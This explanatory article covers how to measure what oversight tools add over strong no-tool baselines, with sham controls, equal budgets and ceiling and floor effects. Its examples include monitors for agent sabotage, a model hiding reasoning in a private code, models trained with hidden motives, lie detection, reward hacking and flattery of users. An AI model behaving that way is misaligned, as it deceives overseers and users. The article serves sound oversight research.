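# Measuring What Oversight Tools Add: Strong No-Tool Baselines in Alignment Research

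## What does it mean to say that an oversight tool helped?

An oversight tool is anything meant to help an evaluator judge an AI system. The evaluator is the person or model that reaches the verdict, called a judge in debates, an auditor in audits and a monitor in monitoring. Researchers build these tools because AI systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for them cannot easily check. But evaluators often reach the right verdict without a tool, so a right verdict reached with one is weak evidence that the tool helped.

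An audit at the AI company Anthropic shows the difficulty. Early versions of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers investigated this with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal numbers into readable text. In one transcript, the text suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. Following that lead, the researchers found malformed training data, in which prompts translated into English were paired with answers still in the original language.

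Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, later tested whether anyone needed the tool to think of this explanation. They wrote a description of the behaviour that left out the cause, gave it to two older Claude models whose training data predate the autoencoder paper, and asked each model ten times for its five most likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the malformed data first in nine of the ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked it first in three attempts and in its top three in six. For the other three case studies taken from the autoencoder paper, both models ranked the published cause in their top three in at least eight of ten attempts.

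The auditors still had to check the training data to confirm the guess. The tool pointed them to the right place, but an auditor who had asked a chat model for ideas instead would probably have had the same lead. We can't tell from the story how much longer that would have taken.

### Four kinds of tool

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings and are meant to reveal evidence that never reaches its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language companion to the research paper, describes such evidence as "things the model knows but doesn't say".

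In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Each debater has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge might miss alone. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer.

A critique model reads a piece of work, such as a computer program, and describes the problems it finds, so the evaluator can check specific claims instead of searching the whole program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

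Monitors flag harmful behaviour by an AI agent as it works. A basic monitor uses the agent's actions. Developers may also give it the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting) or readings from inside the model, hoping to catch intentions that the actions do not reveal.

### Baselines and uplift

The no-tool baseline is the score of the same evaluator on the same cases without the tool. Uplift is the difference:

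uplift = average score with case material and tool − average score with case material alone

Case material means whatever the evaluator would have without the tool, such as the question, the transcript, or the program. The score can be accuracy or any other measure, as long as both terms use the same one.

Leaving out the no-tool baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, showed them a debate, and asked again. Human judges improved by about 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, dropped by about 6 points, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance (p = .068). Comparing only the final scores would make it look as if debate worked better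 for the model. The humans started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Seeing the question a second time might also raise scores by itself. As a partial check on this, human judges also answered before and after consultancy, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

A low score can also conceal real uplift. Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a model trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors with the tool found the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, so the uplift was at least nine points. This result is much better evidence for the tool than the Russian replies are.

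An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) defines the uplift from reasoning text as the performance gap between monitors that can read it and monitors that see only actions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for the gain over a monitor that sees only the prompt, which is usually a weaker baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether there is any uplift at all. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the critique model CriticGPT improved the performance of individual people, but the person and the model together did no better than the model alone.

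### Why evaluators succeed without a tool

Evaluators without a tool draw mainly on priors and surface cues. A prior is what the evaluator already believes about likely answers before seeing evidence from the case. One debate in the study by Carro and colleagues was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Before reading any of the arguments, a judge who remembers Concorde will probably choose the existing market, which is correct, while one who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean towards exploratory research. The models that guessed at malformed training data were presumably relying on a prior too, since anyone who knows how language models learn will suspect the data when a model behaves oddly.

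A surface cue is a visible feature of the text or task that predicts the answer without the information the tool should supply. For example, researchers have looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, by comparing the model's internal state on benchmark questions with its state on ordinary chat. But benchmark questions follow rigid templates such as multiple choice, while chat is free-form, so format alone could separate the two sets. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore uses a two-by-two design, in which test questions and genuine requests each appear in both benchmark and casual form, so that format no longer predicts which prompts are tests.

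### What the tools read

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, computes on them and converts the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. White-box methods use activations or the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Much black-box work is elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal information through prompts, repeated sampling or prefilled answers. To prefill an answer, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

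The simplest white-box tool is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. It multiplies each number in an activation vector *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. The probe learns whatever separates those examples, which may not be the property its builders intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a re-examination of eight published probes for truth, lying and deception, notes that the composition of the training data affects how well a probe separates the intended concept from spurious ones.

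Researchers often score probes and monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC describes only the cases used to compute it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on a paired version of this measure when an inserted instruction told the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without such an instruction.

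A probe answers one question that its designers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more open-ended. They rewrite an activation vector as a small number of active features, each ideally with a readable meaning, and the evaluator reads short descriptions of those features. Activation verbalisers go further and produce prose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one type, the activation oracle, to answer ordinary-language questions about activations. Another type, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

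To score any of these tools, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. One source is the model organism, a model they have trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 of them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that many evaluations never check whether prompting alone would have uncovered the behaviour. An apparent gain from a white-box tool may therefore come from elicitation, a problem the paper calls the elicitation confounder.

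### Accurate output, new information, better decisions

Claims that a tool "works" tend to conflate three things: its output is accurate, its output contains information the evaluator lacked, and the evaluator makes better decisions because of it, which is the only one of the three that counts as uplift.

Accuracy is already hard to establish for tools that describe a model's internals, because nobody has an independent record of what the activations mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. An autoencoder's description of Claude's activations suggested that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted Claude's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is some evidence that the description matched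 something real. But the same tool also invents details, including phrases that appear nowhere in the transcript. A good reconstruction score doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions reached nearly the usual reconstruction accuracy while 99.3% of its statements remained implausible.

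An evaluator may learn nothing new from an accurate description. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, give the example of a model that has read a text about someone called Alice. A verbaliser receives the model's activations and names her country. It may have decoded the country from the activations, or it may have recovered only her name and supplied the country from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" only if it can be obtained by inspecting the model's internals but not through black-box access.

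Information can be new to an evaluator without being privileged. A critique that points to a bug on line 400 tells a reviewer who stopped at line 50 something new, even though the reviewer could have read that line. A tool can also extract something from a model's internals that the evaluator had already guessed. The only way to find out what the evaluator lacks is to see how they do without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues, in the study that tested the guesses about the Russian replies, also asked a model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The autoencoder's text contained supporting clues for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not, so the clues had some predictive value. Used alone, they predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60. The predictor that read only the transcript scored 0.77, and adding the clues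 raised this by 0.001.

New information can fail to improve the verdict, or make it worse. In one of their examples, a model looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The model had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Reading only the transcript, the predictor gave a 56% chance that changing the default would change the behaviour, which was on the correct side of 50%. The autoencoder's text mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that the model had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%.

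Anwar and colleagues put this gap between information and its use into mathematics. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning text and Y the property that the monitor must detect, such as cheating on a coding test. For an ideal monitor, with perfect knowledge of the system, they prove that the uplift δ from reading Z as well as X satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. If the reasoning adds nothing to the prompt, the uplift is zero. If it adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. An ideal monitor also never loses by reading more, because it can ignore what does not help.

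Real evaluators have no such protection. Anwar and colleagues attribute a real monitor's shortfall to two kinds of error. In an information gap, the monitor misreads the model's reasoning, as it would if the model wrote in a private code. In an elicitation error, the monitor understands what the model will do but misjudges whether that counts as the behaviour it is looking for, perhaps because a persuasive excuse has distracted it. They expect elicitation errors to account for most of the shortfall with current models.

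A measured uplift of zero is ambiguous, because the tool may have provided no useful information or the evaluator may have failed to use it. Scoring the tool's output separately from the evaluator's verdict, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, helps distinguish these cases. A positive uplift does not prove that the output was accurate, since a description that is wrong in its details can still lead an auditor to the right batch of training data.

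## Which baseline should a tool be compared with?

Uplift is performance with the tool minus baseline performance, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the tool. In an invented example, auditors read transcripts of an AI agent writing software and decide whether it sabotaged the work, which it did in half the cases. For each transcript, a new interpretability tool gives them a paragraph about the agent's activations. With the tool, they are right 81% of the time.

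Guessing would give 50%. Auditors who read the transcripts without the tool score 74%. They score 75% when the researchers shuffle the tool's paragraphs so that each describes a different transcript from the one being read. Auditors who get no paragraphs but use the same time, tokens and queries to ask the agent further questions score 80%. Auditors with the tool score 81%, an improvement of 31, 7, 6 or 1 points, depending on the baseline.

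All four figures are correct. Most of the 31 points come from the auditors' ability to read a transcript. The 7 points show that giving them the tool improved their verdicts, and the 6 points show that the improvement came from the information about each case in the paragraphs. The 1-point figure is the relevant one for a laboratory choosing between buying the tool and paying for more questioning.

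### From chance to best practice

The table lists the main baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What the evaluator has | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | The evaluator, the case and the tool together contain some information |
| Prior | The question, with the case hidden | The verdict draws on more than background knowledge |
| Case material | The transcript, program or question and answer | Adding the tool improved the verdicts |
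| Sham tool | The case, plus random, shuffled or untrained output in the same form | The content of the output helped |
| Equal effort | The case, plus the same time, tokens and queries for ordinary prompting | The tool is a better use of that effort |
| Simpler tool | The case, plus a cheaper method | The extra complexity pays for itself |
| AI alone | No evaluator: the tool's AI gives the verdict | The evaluator and the AI do better together than the AI does by itself |
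| Best existing practice | Whatever a competent team would use today | Adopting the tool would improve on current work |

The order of the baselines can change from task to task. An AI working alone may do worse than a person with a transcript, and the best existing practice is sometimes a very simple tool.

Even a chance baseline has to be chosen carefully. If 90% of transcripts are harmless, an evaluator who always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time. Guessing can also succeed on open-ended tasks. In the auditing benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues built, an AI investigator ends with ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. The 14 possible behaviours include flattering users and deferring to them when they are wrong. Someone who had never used the model might identify some of these by listing ten common failings. Finding out how many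 requires a baseline in which the investigator guesses without seeing the case.

On the same benchmark, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. A new tool that reached 45% would be almost ten points better than chat but thirteen points worse than an existing method.

### Sham tools

A sham tool, like a placebo in a drug trial, gives the evaluator output in the same form as the real tool's but with the useful information removed. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether an evaluator improved because of what the real tool's output contained or because any extra text made them look at the case more carefully.

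In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) applied this control to written explanations. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a sham explanation written for another case. Accuracy was thus 2.1 points higher with the real explanation than with the sham, and across five tasks the researchers found no reliable improvement. The judges became more confident, but the presence of text alone was enough to cause this. Both models are now old, and people may react differently.

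A sham can also test whether the timing of a tool's output matters. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a system that warns AI agents when a program they rely on has failed without reporting an error. In the sham condition, the researchers held back each warning and attached the same text to a later result that showed no fault. Correctly timed warnings raised the share of completed tasks by 7.0 percentage points for one model and 5.3 for another, compared with no warning. The gain over the sham was 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). With only 57 tasks per model, the study could have missed a real difference of a few points.

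Attaching the warning to every result worked even better, adding 14.0 and 21.1 points over no warning. The message that carried the warning also named substitute programs, and an audit after the runs found that nine of the second model's fourteen extra successes began with a call to one of them. Much of the benefit may have come from that list, which the agents could have been given without any failure detector.

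The choice of sham depends on what the researchers want to rule out. Shuffling the tool's output between cases keeps its style and usual subject matter and removes only the connection to the case at hand. Random output removes the style too. Running the tool on an untrained model, whose weights are still random, keeps the input text and removes everything the model learned.

Shams can also fail. If a shuffled paragraph is plainly about something else, the auditor may ignore it, and then it no longer controls for the effect of reading more text. If the auditor trusts the paragraph, it may mislead them and make the real tool look better than it is. A sham score well below the no-tool score is a sign that the sham is misleading the auditor.

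### Where these controls came from

Several of these baselines are older than the tools now compared with them. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It beat that simpler method on six of the ten datasets they tried.

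The classifier was picking up habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, paired with the contradicting hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them. If writers often produce contradictions by adding "not", a classifier can predict the label from that word alone.

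AI-written examples have the same weakness. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on examples GPT-4 wrote. Many tests of oversight tools now use AI-written cases, so this baseline matters as much as it did in 2018.

Its modern counterpart for interpretability is the input-only baseline. Li and colleagues gave a model the text that another model had read, without the activations. On average, the model given only the text answered questions about it as well as or better than the activation verbalisers did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) presents tests designed to resist what it calls text inversion, where the oracle recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that text.

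Probes needed a different control, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Grammar is no help with this, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined

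selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

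*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels. Activations usually reveal which word the model has read, and a probe needs only that to predict these labels. A prompt-based probe in the paper scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

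Researchers have since adapted the control to test for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state copied from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve the task when it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detected more than position.

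The untrained-model sham goes back to research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. The maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, so they could not have depended on what the model had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, also produced images much like the maps from the two methods that failed.

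*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided BackProp passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One failed check is therefore weak evidence that a method fails on all tasks.

Newer methods have since failed the same check, including the automated scores for SAE features examined in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making the check routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model could partly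 predict whether film reviews were positive.

### Making the comparison fair

A well-chosen baseline can still mislead if the two conditions differ in anything besides the tool. If auditors with a tool also get an extra hour, any gain could come from the extra time. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether AI agents could predict the decisions of models trained to follow a hidden rule. Every agent saw the same ten decisions and predicted the same held-out cases. The agents that used language models also got the same instructions, so only the tool's output differed. The researchers included two simple methods that use no language model, one of which copies the answer from the most similar known case.

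Budgets that are equal on one measure can be unequal on another. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator 25,000 tokens and 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. The token limit covered what the investigator wrote but not what the tools returned. Some tools also used an auxiliary model to write many prompts and collect the answers, so an investigator with one of these tools had far more evidence to work with under the same limit. This comparison is reasonable for finding which tool helps an investigator most, but it doesn't show which tool makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

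Tuning matters at least as much as budget. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, all the black-box techniques in that study scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, about the same as ordinary chat. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text without the usual chat format. It reached 58.0% when an auxiliary model wrote the inputs. A researcher who compared a polished new tool with the earlier version of text completion would have credited the tool with more than twenty points that came from engineering. The team tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, using quick checks of whether a tool's output was informative.

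Unequal tuning is acceptable when it works against the conclusion. Researchers who report that a tool helps should have tuned the baseline thoroughly, while those who report that it doesn't should have tuned the tool thoroughly. Karvonen and colleagues, who reported no uplift, revised their tools' prompts by hand and then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings. They also varied how many times the predictor could use each tool, from two to ten. None of this produced a gain, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for their result.

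Blinding prevents expectations from affecting the result. An auditor who knows that a paragraph is a sham will disregard it, and a grader who knows which answers came from the tool may mark them generously. Whoever prepares the test cases can also leak the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model describe each edit to a prompt without showing it the edit's effect, so that the wording could not reveal that effect.

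Using the same cases in both conditions prevents an easier batch from making a tool look better than it is, and makes the estimate more precise. In the invented example, suppose each condition covers 2,000 transcripts. If the transcripts differ between conditions, the 95% margin of error on the gap between 81% and 80% is about 2.5 points. Now suppose both groups judge the same 2,000 transcripts, with only the tool group right on 5% of them and only the questioning group right on 4%. The margin falls to about 1.3 points, though the one-point gap could still be due to chance. People can't judge a case a second time without being influenced by the first, so studies with human evaluators need to assign cases and conditions at random.

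Researchers should choose the main baseline before they see any results. Otherwise the team in the example could report 31 points while a sceptic reports 1 from the same data. *Outcome Monitors* registered the comparison with the sham as its main test in advance, which is why its 0.88-point result deserves more weight than the 21.1-point one. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small models can learn to repair their own code, sets a stricter standard. It credits the content of a method only if the method passes both a test for any effect and a test against a placebo of the same form. It claims an effect found during exploration only after measuring it again on fresh outputs.

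### What the auditor knows beforehand

The no-tool baseline depends on what the evaluator has been told. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured this with Petri, a program in which one AI model, the auditor, invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, the target. A panel of three other models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

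Some auditors got no extra material. Others could browse a real codebase, which earlier work had found to make scenarios more realistic, or read transcripts of the target working on a related benchmark. Each average below comes from 20 audits, except one that comes from 18.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
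| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

Auditors given the transcripts scored much higher than auditors given no extra material, but the transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark paper, which explains what the benchmark tests. When the researchers gave auditors the abstract alone, scores rose almost as much, so most of the gain came from background that any auditor could have had from the start. When auditors had a different description of reward hacking, taken from another study, the transcripts made no difference, although a library of codebases still lowered scores in three of the four pairs. For the other two behaviours, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad suggestion, neither resource had a consistent effect.

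The choice of auditor also changed the baseline. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.70 as the target when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.78 when another copy of Grok did. Slater and colleagues suggest piloting such studies with several auditor models. The scores measure how much bad behaviour an auditor provoked, and nobody knows the correct value. The codebase may have made auditors less inventive, or it may have made the scenarios realistic enough that the target behaved better. In the second case, the lower score could be more useful.

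### Can a baseline be too strong?

One could object that a strong enough baseline makes every tool look useless, because ordinary methods can match almost any tool given enough time and money. Karvonen and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem when they asked predictors about the effects of prompt edits. No explanation tool can beat making the edit and seeing what happens, which anyone with access to the model could do.

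They therefore did not let the predictors run experiments on the model. They wanted the task to stand in for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model acted differently because it had silently recognised a test. Leaving out the strongest baseline makes sense for that purpose. But an engineer who only wants to know what one edit does can make the edit and see, so that is the right baseline and using the tools would waste time.

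The baseline should be whatever the people making the decision would do without the tool. A scientist who wants to know whether a method extracts any information from activations needs an input-only baseline or a sham version of the method, and the method's cost hardly matters. A laboratory planning its next audit needs the best existing practice at the same cost. A company deciding whether to keep human reviewers needs the AI's score on its own.

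The baseline also has to work under the conditions the tool is meant for. Questioning a model is a strong baseline if the model answers honestly, but many interpretability tools are meant for models that may not. Zhong and colleagues compared white-box tools with prompting and found where the tools were needed. Prompting matched or beat every tool when models explained their decisions truthfully, but the better tools added 3 to 5 points when the explanations were missing or false.

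A tool can add something to a baseline even when the two score about the same. In the invented example, the tool scored 81% and the extra questioning 80%, but they failed on partly different transcripts. Both failed on only 15% of the transcripts, so an auditor who had both, and always knew which to trust, would be right 85% of the time. A laboratory that already questions its models thoroughly should therefore compare the tool plus that questioning with the same questioning alone.

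## How do ceiling and floor effects distort a tool's measured gain?

A tool's measured gain can be large on one set of cases and almost zero on another purely because the cases differ in difficulty. If evaluators are nearly always right without the tool, it has little room to improve their accuracy, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when the cases are so hard that nobody reaches the right answer, even if the tool supplies useful information.

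Ceiling and floor effects both appear in Pando, Zhong and colleagues' test of how well agents predict models' rule-based decisions. Each rule depended on one to four fields of the input, such as a risk estimate or whether logging was on. The table compares agents that saw only ten example decisions with agents that also saw the output of relevance patching, a white-box method that estimates how much each field contributed to a decision. The models in these rows were not trained to explain themselves.

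| Fields in the rule | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Uplift in accuracy (points) | Uplift in naming the right fields (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 | 22.7 |

For one field, even a perfect tool could have added only 5.6 points. For four others, both groups of agents scored close to what they would have by always giving the more common answer, which is right 50% to 60% of the time.

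The last column shows a different score, F1, which penalises agents both for missing a relevant field and for naming an irrelevant one. On this score the tool's advantage was almost four times as large at four fields as at one. With the tool, agents were much better at identifying which fields mattered, but a four-field rule has 15 branching points whose thresholds can all differ, and ten examples are too few to determine them. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of what the tool provided. Scoring an intermediate step, as Zhong and colleagues did, is a good way to find information hidden by a floor.

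### Ceilings in studies of debate and assistance

Tools that pass on another AI's knowledge are also limited by how much more that AI knows than the evaluator. Carro and colleagues warn that their proprietary debaters were only slightly more capable than the judges, which may partly explain why debate gave mixed results with AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had no effect in the two pairings where critic and judge were about equally able.

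An AI that is almost always right causes the opposite problem, because it leaves a tool little room to show a gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people answered questions with an AI's help. Showing them opposing arguments, or having the AI guide their research, gave no overall advantage over consulting the AI alone, which was already highly accurate.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, take this to its extreme. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be right more than 90% of the time while providing no oversight at all. Their alternative is to have the AI argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and compare how far the judge believes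 it in each case:

agent score difference = log(belief when the AI is truthful) − log(belief when it lies)

If a judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the difference is zero, no matter how honest the AI usually is.

### Normalised gain

One way to compare uplifts from different starting points is to divide each by the room available:

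normalised gain = (tool − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In Pando the ceiling is 100%, because the researchers tested agents only on inputs where the model followed its rule. The normalised gain is 2.2/5.6, or 39%, with one field and 6.5/16.1, or 40%, with two. The tool therefore removed about the same share of the errors in both cases, although the raw uplift was three times as large with two fields. Normalising corrects for a ceiling but not for a floor, and with four fields the normalised gain is only 8%.

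*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses the same ratio to score training methods devised by AI agents. The best method closed 82% of the gap to perfect scores on deception benchmarks and 26% on sycophancy benchmarks. Each figure is a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve even one of them scores zero overall.

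Low starting points can also distort raw gains, because a task with more room to improve may gain more points for the same effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) therefore adds a control to the ratio, a second skill that also started low. It concludes that training especially helped the model's weakest skill only if that skill closed more of its gap than the control did.

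Raw uplift is still the better figure for a laboratory that wants to know how many more verdicts will be right. If baseline accuracy is 98%, a tool that halves the errors adds only one correct verdict per hundred.

### Performance gap recovered

The ceiling need not be a perfect score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured one directly. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. A strong model learned a task from the weak model's imperfect answers, while a second copy learned it from the correct answers, to show what the strong model could do with perfect supervision. They defined

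performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling copy 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied the weak model's mistakes exactly would get 0.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across 22 language datasets was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions. The basic method, without this change, recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

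In a study of an oversight tool, the evaluator without the tool takes the weak model's place. The ceiling could be the score of an evaluator who has the information the tool is supposed to convey, such as a judge who can read the full text the debaters are arguing about.

### Small gaps and unknown ceilings

Both ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. Suppose the weak model scores 79%, the student 79.5% and the ceiling copy 80%. The PGR is 0.5, but an error of half a point in the student's score would make it 0 or 1. With a 20-point gap between the weak model and the ceiling copy, the same error would change the PGR by only 0.025.

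EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models, had this problem on four of its 25 datasets. All three models scored above 0.999 AUROC on those four, so the group excluded those datasets. It still had to cut off some extremely low PGRs in one of its graphs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, avoided the problem by choosing a pair of models with a substantial gap between them, and also made sure that the weak model did better than chance.

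Averaging ratios lets one tiny gap dominate the result. If a tool gains 10 points out of a possible 20 on one task and loses 2 points on another where it could have gained only 1, its normalised gains are 0.5 and −2, which average −0.75. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 8/21, or 0.38. Researchers can also report the median, as Burns and colleagues did, or set a minimum gap before they see the results. They should always include the raw scores so readers can see how large each gap was.

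Sometimes nobody knows the ceiling. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that some behaviour shifts caused by small prompt edits can't be predicted from anything a reader could currently describe. The best available reference score may also fall below the true ceiling. *FUSE* (2026) describes a way to combine several AI verifiers to pick the best of 50 answers to each question. On 649 hard exam questions, a random pick was right 52.1% of the time, the best single verifier 53.5% and the combination 54.3%. If the best single verifier is the ceiling, the combination has a normalised gain of 157%. But a perfect picker would score 100%, because the researchers dropped every question for which all the answers were wrong, and against that ceiling the normalised gain is 5%.

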